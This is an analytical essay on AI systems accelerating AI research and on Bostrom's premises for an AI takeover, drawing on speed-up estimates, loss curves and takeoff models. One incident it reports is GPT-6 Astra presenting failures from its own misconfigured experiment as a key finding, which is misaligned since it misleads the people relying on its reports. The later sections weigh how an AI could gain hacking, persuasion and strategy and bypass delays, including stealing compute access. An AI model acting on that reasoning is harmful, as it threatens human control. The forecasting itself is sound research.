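Anthropic's public and private accounts of its speed-up from AI differ noticeably. In August, its published risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from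 them was low.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of it, and compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds, the figure is 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

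Software progress in turn needs both labor and experiments. If the two count equally and the supply of experimental compute hasn't sped up, the speed of progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range therefore becomes 4 to 9. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas faster than usual, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from their internal models.

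The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. Suppose progress is only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure when it includes all developers. If software used to supply half of all progress, software progress has to be 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times the labor. If AI is responsible for only 80% of that acceleration, the labor multiplier drops to about 2.7. The self-reports could still be right in that case, but this calculation would no longer support them.

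Davidson considers what the assessment implies about each of the three links in the feedback loop. More capable models supply more research labor, the labor increases total research effort, and the effort makes better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe. For the second link, labor has grown much faster than before while compute has not, and progress has still roughly doubled, so compute can't be as tight a bottleneck as some economists have argued. It could still become one later, when AI labor is far more abundant. Davidson raises his estimate only slightly for the third link, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

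This is a sensible way to divide up the evidence, and it shows how much depends on the 80%. If reinforcement learning caused most of the acceleration, we have learned little from AI labor about compute bottlenecks, because compute had less extra research effort to hold back. In that case, a new method made research more productive for a while, which has happened many times without AI's help.

METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that this might change soon.

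### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

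This is the clearest case of AI writing most of a company's code without a measurable speed-up in its models' progress. The index stayed steady, but AI may have kept DeepMind from slowing down. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may have supplied some of it.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a rather different account. In an interview that The News International reported on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, by which he meant that AI was helping to build its successors. He gave no figures. The situation may have changed since the October report, or he may have been describing help already included in the report's steady trend. Anthropic's researchers may be getting more from AI than DeepMind's are. The two companies use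 different indexes, so outsiders cannot compare their trends directly.

### Pretraining loss

One drawback of benchmarks is that developers train for them. OpenAI published a different kind of record on November 22, 2026, covering 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning.

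The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

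overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has fallen below 0.8 for newer models. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. METR later estimated that loss was falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend.

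AI doing AI research is one possible cause, but another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of delayed work arrived at once. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up its pretraining during that time. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, added the ideas people had developed in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it already had.

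The early data fit this well. Most of the fall before 2026 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The old rate of 0.022 a year therefore averages one large drop and a long plateau. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76, spread evenly over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4, comes to about 0.043 a year, which is twice the old rate rather than seven times.

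The measurement might be slightly off. Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides text, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company didn't correct for the change, the plateau may look flatter than it was. The change wouldn't explain the drop in 2026, when the new tokenizer was already in use. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

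Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, which allows a partial test of the delayed-work explanation. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from OpenAI's flat stretch before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling. The companies measured loss on different data, so the curves can't be compared point by point. But Anthropic's bend is gentler, as we would expect if much of OpenAI's sharp bend came from catching up, because Anthropic had less catching up to do.

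Loss also misses a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which accompanied Anthropic's curve, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but barely changed the loss.

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a bend in early 2026 to match the one in loss for OpenAI's models. In a research note of December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of written reasoning. This may explain the mismatch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models could have improved mainly by reasoning better at length, while their loss stayed nearly flat. In 2026, better prediction could have accounted for more of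 the improvement. Since the indexes let models write as much as they need, they would reflect both kinds of improvement, and the overall trend could stay fairly smooth.

METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. If it is right, the sevenfold figure reflects a change in where OpenAI's progress comes from more than in how fast its models become useful. The hypothesis doesn't settle how much of the work AI did, which a loss curve can't show.

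### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue with compute and human labor held fixed, and they estimate how close today's models are to it. A company can progress twice as fast without meeting this definition. Anthropic has kept adding chips, and people still do much of its research.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that two effects add up to more than 1. The first is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which includes ideas getting harder to find. The second works through capability, since more efficient algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models make researchers more productive. The size of the second effect is found by multiplying these two steps. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.8% to capability, and each 1% gain in capability adds 0.5%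 to the rate of improvement, the second effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

Their threshold of 15% more research productivity for each point on the Epoch index comes from a short calculation. Algorithms that are about 2.7 times as efficient (the number *e*, which makes the logarithms simple) correspond to roughly 6.5 points. When r is 1, those 6.5 points have to make research about 2.7 times as productive too. The gain needed per point is therefore

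1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or about 15%

The observed figure of 9% spreads the engineers' reported fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%

Claude would have had to make the engineers nearly 12 times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. If it only doubled their productivity, which is quite possible given how inaccurate self-reports have been, the gain was about 4% per point.

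The threshold also moves with r. It is 1/(6.5 × r), so the disagreements over r carry straight through to it:

| r | Gain needed per point | Gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 137-fold |
| 0.83 | 19% | 19-fold |
| 1 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.44 | 11% | 5.5-fold |

The percentages are logarithmic, so the ordinary equivalents are slightly higher. A fourfold gain is almost enough for the loop if r is 1.44, the central estimate for computer vision, but today's models fall far short if r is 0.5, which is roughly its value after Ho and Whitfill's penalty for limited compute.

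The newer self-reports would fit the view that recent points have raised productivity more than the early ones did. If the rise from a fourfold speed-up with Opus 4.8 to a twelvefold one with Anthropic's internal models is real, productivity has tripled again. With r at 1, the gain per point would exceed the threshold if the internal models are less than about seven points better than Opus 4.8. If they are fifteen points better, the gain is only about 7% per point, less than the earlier average.

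AI companies could replace most of this guesswork with records they already have. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how the companies divide research spending between staff, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company removed them from the published assessment.

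## Whether better AI research yields every other skill

Most of the gains measured inside AI companies are in programming, mathematics and model training. Bostrom's third premise is that an AI could turn such gains into skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking, business and engineering. His idea of indirect reach makes this plausible in the long run, since the AI could build whatever skills it lacked. But building a skill takes materials, and skill at AI research may not supply all of them.

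The AI might find a general improvement that raises every skill at once. Pretraining has often worked this way. A network that gets better at predicting text usually gets better at law, chemistry and French too, because the text contains all of them. An AI that invented a better architecture could therefore improve its successor in fields it had never studied. The successor would still need training data from those fields to learn from, and the AI would need tests in enough of them to see whether a change had helped. Without those tests, the AI would keep whatever raised the successor's scores in programming and mathematics, including changes that did nothing for negotiation or made it worse.

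The AI could instead train its successor in one missing skill, such as negotiating office leases. It would need examples to begin with, because if the model never gets a lease signed, training has no success to reinforce. It would also need a way to score each attempt. If the score is just the rent, the model may learn to win low rents with promises the tenant can't keep. Without a simulated landlord to practice with, the successor would have to learn from real ones, who take weeks to reach a deal and remember being cheated.

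Developers already do a lot of this deliberate training. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment to fix one observed failure. Reed also quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says developers "used to get bundles of capabilities with each scale" but now have to work for each one.

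Reed doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence quickly by adding one skill at a time. But building a training environment is programming, so AI engineers could do it. Even at a human pace of one environment a week each, 10,000 of them would build 10,000 a week. Learning skills one by one needn't be slow, as long as the AI engineers can tell what success looks like in each.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

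Cunningham and colleagues build this worry into their model of AI progress by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so that research could keep accelerating while AI's skills in the wider world improved at their old pace, or more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks, while a shortage of data may hold back more practical skills.

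In words, their condition is that broad capabilities accelerate without outside help if the acceleration in algorithmic efficiency outweighs any decline in how much each further gain in efficiency adds to broad capabilities. In symbols, it is

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) · ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it is rising, C₁ is narrow capability and C₂ is broad capability. ε(y, x) is the percentage by which y rises when x rises by 1%. The first two terms are the condition for AI research alone to accelerate. Economists call the last term a superelasticity, and it measures how the link from efficiency to broad capability strengthens or weakens as efficiency rises.

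If the first two terms add up to 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises efficiency's percentage growth rate by about 15%. If each doubling also weakens the link to broad capabilities by 10%, the last term is about −0.15 and the total is 1.05, so broad progress still speeds up by about 3% per doubling. If each doubling weakens the link by 20%, the total is 0.88 and broad progress slows. After ten doublings in that case, efficiency's percentage growth rate would be four times what it was at the start, while broad capabilities would be improving less than half as fast as they were.

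Nobody has measured the last term for broad capabilities. For AI capability as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. This mildly supports Bostrom's premise. But the index combines benchmarks, which mostly test tasks with checkable answers, so it may have little to do with an AI's ability to run a company.

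The boundary between narrow and general progress is also blurred. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, which would affect the real economy, though very unevenly. They also describe how an AI trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a learning algorithm that needs few examples and keeps learning while in use, which would help with almost everything.

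Bostrom's premise nearly requires a discovery like this, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI research agents may be good at concrete improvements to algorithms and much worse at major breakthroughs in how models learn.

### Solved theorems and miscounted mugs

AI's abilities are currently very uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has done computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, but makes mistakes on questions most people find easy. The exam has 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front aren't steaming.

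The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the five best averaged 85.8%. When one correct answer in four tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably. An AI that gets each easy step right 97% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes.

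Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. Models therefore probably fail more often on this exam than on easy tasks in general, though the exam does show where they fail. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less there than with text.

Other recent tests have found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. Perception caused 53% and abstract reasoning only 5%. Where five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests that the weakness is common across developers. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra failed about 62% of the counting questions on every one of three runs. GPT-6 Astra then did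 best on most of the 21 abilities tested but trailed a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving color.

This is decent evidence against the idea that general gains lift every skill together. If they did, models that help to prove famous theorems should also be able to count the mugs in a picture. It is much weaker evidence that deliberate training would fail, because counting is easy to score. A developer can generate a million pictures with a known number of mugs in each. Most likely, the developers had better uses for their time or current designs handle images badly, and an AI researcher could work on either problem.

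Models can be very good at perception in other respects. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgments. On questions about whether one object is near another and how many objects are nearby, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but a 14-point gap makes a general inability to see unlikely.

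### Doing Epoch's work

Epoch AI has tested AI on something closer to an ordinary job. It gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

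The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that took judgment. Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for one in the same style, but the model produced a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra, which had a strong record in mathematics, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, without checking whether its own setup was working.

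In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. All six still fell short of the employee standard, even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that leads an index built from benchmarks therefore may not be able to do this work unaided.

These results can also be read more optimistically. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop tasks once AI can do them, the results will keep showing that AI can't do the job until very little of the job is left.

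Comparisons between fields don't show a simple split between computing and everything else. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Those gaps are small compared with the 16 points that Claude models gained overall between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, as we would expect if general gains still accounted for much of the progress.

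GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, even though Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe it as bad at software engineering. The best all-round model is evidently not always the best programmer. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2026) found that AI succeeded more often at text-based tasks from construction and maintenance jobs than at those from legal and IT jobs. This is probably because the paperwork in construction and maintenance is easier, and it doesn't show that AI can do the physical work in those jobs, such as fixing a boiler.

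After trying Fable 5.2, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer, and that its gaps are no longer just simple errors. This standard leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, which most of the skills on Bostrom's list require.

### The case that skill needs real problems

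Reed thinks these gaps will last, because nobody can become good at solving problems without a supply of those problems. On this view, an AI could fully automate AI research and still be unable to run a large company or design a better military drone. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For instance, an isolated AI would improve its scores on tests of statesmanship without becoming a better statesman.

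Reed argues that models become good at what they practice. Reed's example is an AI that could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practicing law. Reed also argues that AI companies lack the data for most kinds of practice. Plenty of text describes negotiation or gives advice about it, but very little records each step of one. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

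Others agree with Reed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written about a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes superintelligent by working throughout the economy. He also points out that AI companies are building one economically valuable skill after another into their models, which they would have less reason to do if they expected the models to generalize well. Herbie Bradley, another writer on AI, objects to the idea that intelligence can grow inside an AI laboratory without anything from outside.

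Reed's point about commentary is good, but it doesn't show that there is almost no relevant data. Companies and governments have emails, contracts, minutes and court filings, even if AI companies can't easily get them. People also start new jobs knowing little more than general principles and a few examples, and many become useful within months. But hardly anyone becomes the best in the world that way. Bostrom's AI has to be far better than rival strategists and the people it has to manipulate, so Reed's argument is stronger against the premise than against a forecast of competent AI office workers.

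### Learning faster

A common reply is that an AI could learn to learn. It wouldn't need to know anything about diplomacy before leaving the data center if it could learn diplomacy from a handful of conversations. Reed answers that an AI couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without testing several on varied real problems.

This answer seems too strong. The AI could test a learning method by withholding from training whole fields that people have already documented. For example, it could train a model on everything except tax law, organic chemistry and chess, then count how many examples the model needed to learn each. A method that did well on a hundred such fields would probably do well on some others.

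Recent models have made progress on a small version of this problem. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the model scored 99.9% and used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra had also become more efficient at learning to solve new environments.

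The environments respond at once, however, and a model can tell when it has finished a level. A diplomat may not learn for years whether a concession was wise, and even then may attribute the result to the wrong cause. A learning algorithm that needs a tenth as many examples helps a lot when examples are scarce, but someone still has to find out how each one turned out.

Reed stresses that contact with the real world takes time that can't be compressed. This argument is much weaker for skills made up of many short, separate encounters, because copies of an AI model, unlike a person, can gain experience in parallel. Suppose a human negotiator handles 1,000 deals in a career, and each deal takes a month. A thousand copies could handle as many in one month and pool what they learned. But they would miss how one deal affects the next, and they couldn't learn to carry out a ten-year plan this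 way.

### Simulations, records and customers

Simulation works best where the rules are known, as in a game, where software can determine the result of each run without waiting for a person. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

Reed prefers the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning for each game, but the plans are usually useless within minutes because the other players don't do what Reed expected. Markets pose the same problem on a larger scale. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that some of the information an AI would need doesn't exist until millions of people reveal their wants through their choices.

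That is a convincing reason why no simulator could predict whether a new product will sell. The missing information matters less in a contest for power than Reed suggests, because the AI's rivals lack it too. A better objection to simulation is that a model may learn to persuade only the simulated people. An AI could check its simulations against records of people's past decisions, but those records can't show how people respond to approaches nobody has tried, which a superhuman persuader would have to use.

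Companies can collect better records. Reed mentions that an AI company could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. AI companies also do some of their own marketing, communications and legal work, and can learn from it as they do from their programming. Still, a record shows only what happened after the choice someone made. If a negotiator accepted a 5% discount, nobody knows whether holding out would have brought 10% or ended the talks. Imitating the people in such records could make an AI as good as they are, but surpassing them would take experiments.

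Customers unintentionally run some of these experiments when they use and correct AI outputs. In a survey by Epoch AI, workers kept about two-thirds of outputs with at most minor edits, made larger revisions to 27%, and largely redid 5%. If customers agreed to share their edits, a developer would have a large supply of corrections in many fields. But edits are an imperfect measure of an output's quality. Epoch AI found no consistent link between how much people edited an output and how much time it saved them, and someone who accepts a bad business plan unchanged may not discover the mistake for a year.

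Reed expects AI to become superintelligent by learning from customers, so he doesn't consider this an objection. A reader of the essay thought the obstacle might be small, since companies will keep deploying AI in the easiest industries first and the models will generalize better as they go. That seems likely, but an AI that learns business from millions of customers isn't getting the skill from AI research alone. It depends on people using it and letting its developer see the results, and it may learn to do a job just as AI changes what the job involves.

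### How soon each skill gets an answer

Each of the other five skills on Bostrom's list includes some work that gets quick results and some that doesn't. The times here are rough estimates.

| Skill | Quick to check | Slow to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Breaking into a copy of known software (seconds to hours) | Staying hidden in a defended network (weeks or months) |
| Engineering | Testing a chip layout in a simulator (minutes to days) | Making a new weapon work in the field (months to years) |
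| Persuasion | Winning a small sale (minutes) | Keeping an ally's loyalty (years) |
| Business | Comparing two advertisements (hours to days) | Building a profitable company (years) |
| Strategy | Winning a game with fixed rules (minutes to hours) | Winning a war (years, with no second try) |

Hacking is the best case for Bostrom's premise, because an AI can do nearly all of its practice on copies of real software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Real targets also have defenders who notice attacks and respond, but an AI can practice against other AIs playing the defenders, which is fairly realistic when the real defenders use AI too.

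In engineering, how much better AI research helps depends on how well people already understand the physics. Reed thinks AI could help design better drones now, but doubts that even a much later model could design a superior one without advice from soldiers or the chance to watch prototypes crash. An AI with very good simulators would need to see fewer crashes, but it would still need some, because a drone also has to survive mud, jamming and tired operators.

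Persuasion and business are well suited to many copies of an AI learning in parallel. An AI that held a million sales conversations could become a better salesperson than anyone alive, and it could test thousands of prices at once. But neither the conversations nor the price tests would teach it much about keeping a coalition together or choosing which company to start. Reed borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that the only informative way to test whether an AI can run a restaurant is to let it open one.

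The AI could try to get around the slow parts by choosing a plan that mostly uses the quick ones. Yudkowsky's takeover scenario is partly like this, since it relies on molecular design and one gullible helper instead of years of politics. An AI that was superb at hacking and simulated engineering could do a lot of harm without being good at diplomacy. But choosing the plan also takes strategy, which the AI would not have practiced in the real world. It could rehearse each part thousands of times, but it would have only one chance to learn how its opponents respond to the whole plan.

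## How long it would take

Bostrom's last premise requires the AI to finish before anyone catches up or stops it, so the argument depends partly on how long the process takes. An AI that starts out good at AI research has to take over the rest of that research, compound its gains, train successors, acquire the skills it lacks and then use them. Thinking faster greatly shortens the first two stages, but it helps less with training runs and even less with construction and other people's decisions.

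### From automated coding to automated research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives specific lengths for some of these stages. Its takeoff begins with AI that can do all of a company's coding. According to a commenter's summary of the scenario on Interconnects, an AI newsletter, people without AI help would then need perhaps five years to build AI that could do the rest of the research. If the AI coders made research five times as fast, it would take one year.

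The AI 2027 scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they thought 75% was closer, which would stretch a one-year takeoff to 16 months. This calculation slows every stage by the same proportion, but a takeoff driven by AIs doing research could start late and still go quickly.

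The five-year figure is harder to defend because the work left after coding is mostly judgment, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed poor judgment. Faster coding would help people teach AI better judgment only if a lack of code was holding them back.

### Several years of progress in one

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start their model when AI has taken over all the research. Three numbers then determine what happens on fixed hardware:

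- The initial jump, which is how much faster software progress becomes when the AI researchers start work. Their range is 2 to 32 times the recent pace.
- The returns to research, r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6.
- The distance to the limit, which is how much more efficient software can become before no further improvement is possible. They allow between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

They run the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They tentatively conclude that there is a roughly 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A year of AI progress here means progress from both software and compute at the recent pace, even though only software improves in the model. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four years ago, in March 2023.

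Making three years of progress in one year doesn't require an explosion in the technical sense. Suppose software used to supply half of all progress, the initial jump makes software progress eight times faster, and r is exactly 1, so that progress never speeds up again. The company then makes eight years of software progress in a year, which is worth four years of overall progress. The 60% estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the jump, and anyone who thinks a shortage of experiments would limit the jump to twofold should give a much lower figure.

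The limit matters more for the 20%. If efficiency had been tripling every year and supplying half of all progress, a limit of 6 factors of ten would allow about 6 years' worth of overall progress, and a limit of 16 would allow about 17. Under the lower limit, ten years' worth of progress would be impossible at any speed.

To estimate the limits, Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and asked others to review the results. He called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range. Accounting for that would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more probable. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), his colleague James Tillman doubts an estimate based on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for balancing a model's size against its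 training data. Applied to brains, the rule implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. This is a good reason to distrust the rule for systems so different from the models it was fitted to, though it doesn't show whether the real limit is higher or lower.

### Waiting for training runs

AI researchers might work out in an afternoon that a new design would be twice as efficient, but the company can't use the design until it has trained a model with it. Eth and Davidson note that training from scratch takes months. If every run took 100 days and everything else were instant, a company would complete fewer than four generations of models a year.

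Developers can shorten training runs by accepting a smaller gain from each one. Suppose software becomes four times as efficient between generations. A developer can train for the usual 100 days and get a model with four times the previous model's effective training compute, or train for 50 days and get one with twice the previous model's. The table shows how long each policy takes to reach a thousandfold increase.

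| | Every run takes 100 days | Each run takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per generation | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Generations | 5 | 10 |
| Total training time | 500 days | 100 days |
| Software improvement needed | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Making each run half as long as the one before saves more than a year of training but requires a million-fold improvement in software instead of a thousandfold one. That is worthwhile if the company has more ideas than it can use, but not if new ideas are quickly getting harder to find. The last run in the second column would also take under two and a half hours, which is probably impossible because each training step builds on the previous one and a model can't learn from a day-long task in a two-hour run. A real company would shorten its runs more gradually and eventually stop shortening them.

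Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found in two analyses that retraining delays the acceleration without preventing it. In its spreadsheet model, an initial training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than 10 months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. An initial run of 30 days makes it take about twice as long, and more than 7 months. A simpler theoretical analysis gives a smaller delay because it assumes that training runs are already very short at the point where the spreadsheet model starts.

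The note is presented as rough, but its basic point doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Bostrom's fastest takeoff, which lasts hours or days, fits a program that edits itself but is very hard to get from a model that has to be retrained. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to account for training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

Some improvements don't require a full training run. A company can train an existing model further, make it cheaper to run, or rewrite the program around it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. An AI trying to improve quickly would look for these first. They would probably run out sooner than improvements to the underlying model, so they are more useful between training runs than as a replacement for them.

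### Skills, buildings and other people

The time the AI needs to acquire a missing skill depends on how many attempts it needs and how long each one takes to produce a result. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 attempts of a month each. A thousand copies working at once would need ten months. If the AI could learn ten times as much from each attempt, they would need one month. Further improvements in learning wouldn't help much, because a single attempt takes a month.

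Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AIs to need far fewer attempts to learn a skill. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he argues that once AI has automated research, weaknesses such as needing so much data will disappear fairly quickly, leaving AIs that learn fast from every kind of experience. AIs would then learn most skills faster, but an AI that needed to know how an ally behaves over five years would still have to wait or guess.

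Using the skills involves delays that have little to do with learning. The construction times below are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other times are rough guesses.

| Wait | Length | What a cleverer AI could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| New data center | 1–2 years | Use existing chips better, rent more, or steal access to them |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5 years | Design better chips for existing factories |
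| Field tests of a weapon | Months to years | Simulate more and test less |
| A government's decision | Weeks to years | Persuade it, or choose a plan that needs no permission |

The right-hand column mostly lists ways of avoiding a wait, since an AI could do little to speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. So the length of this stage depends a lot on the plan. An AI whose plan required a new industry would take years, while one that only needed to break into existing computers might take days.

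The waits also overlap. Companies are already building data centers for models that nobody has designed, so an AI that became superhuman at research in 2028 could use chips that its owners ordered in 2026. Construction would delay it only if it needed more computing power than they had planned for. Forecasters do expect limits on how much gets built. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's very large data centers to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030.

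Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, suggest that the slower loops, through better chips and more factories, could eventually become very fast too. But even *AI 2027* allows more time for physical building than for research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as meant to be faster than about 80% of the possibilities. In it, space colonization begins between about 2029 and the early 2030s, two years or more after superintelligence. Taking control of one planet might need much less building than colonizing space.

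### Would a weaker version come first?

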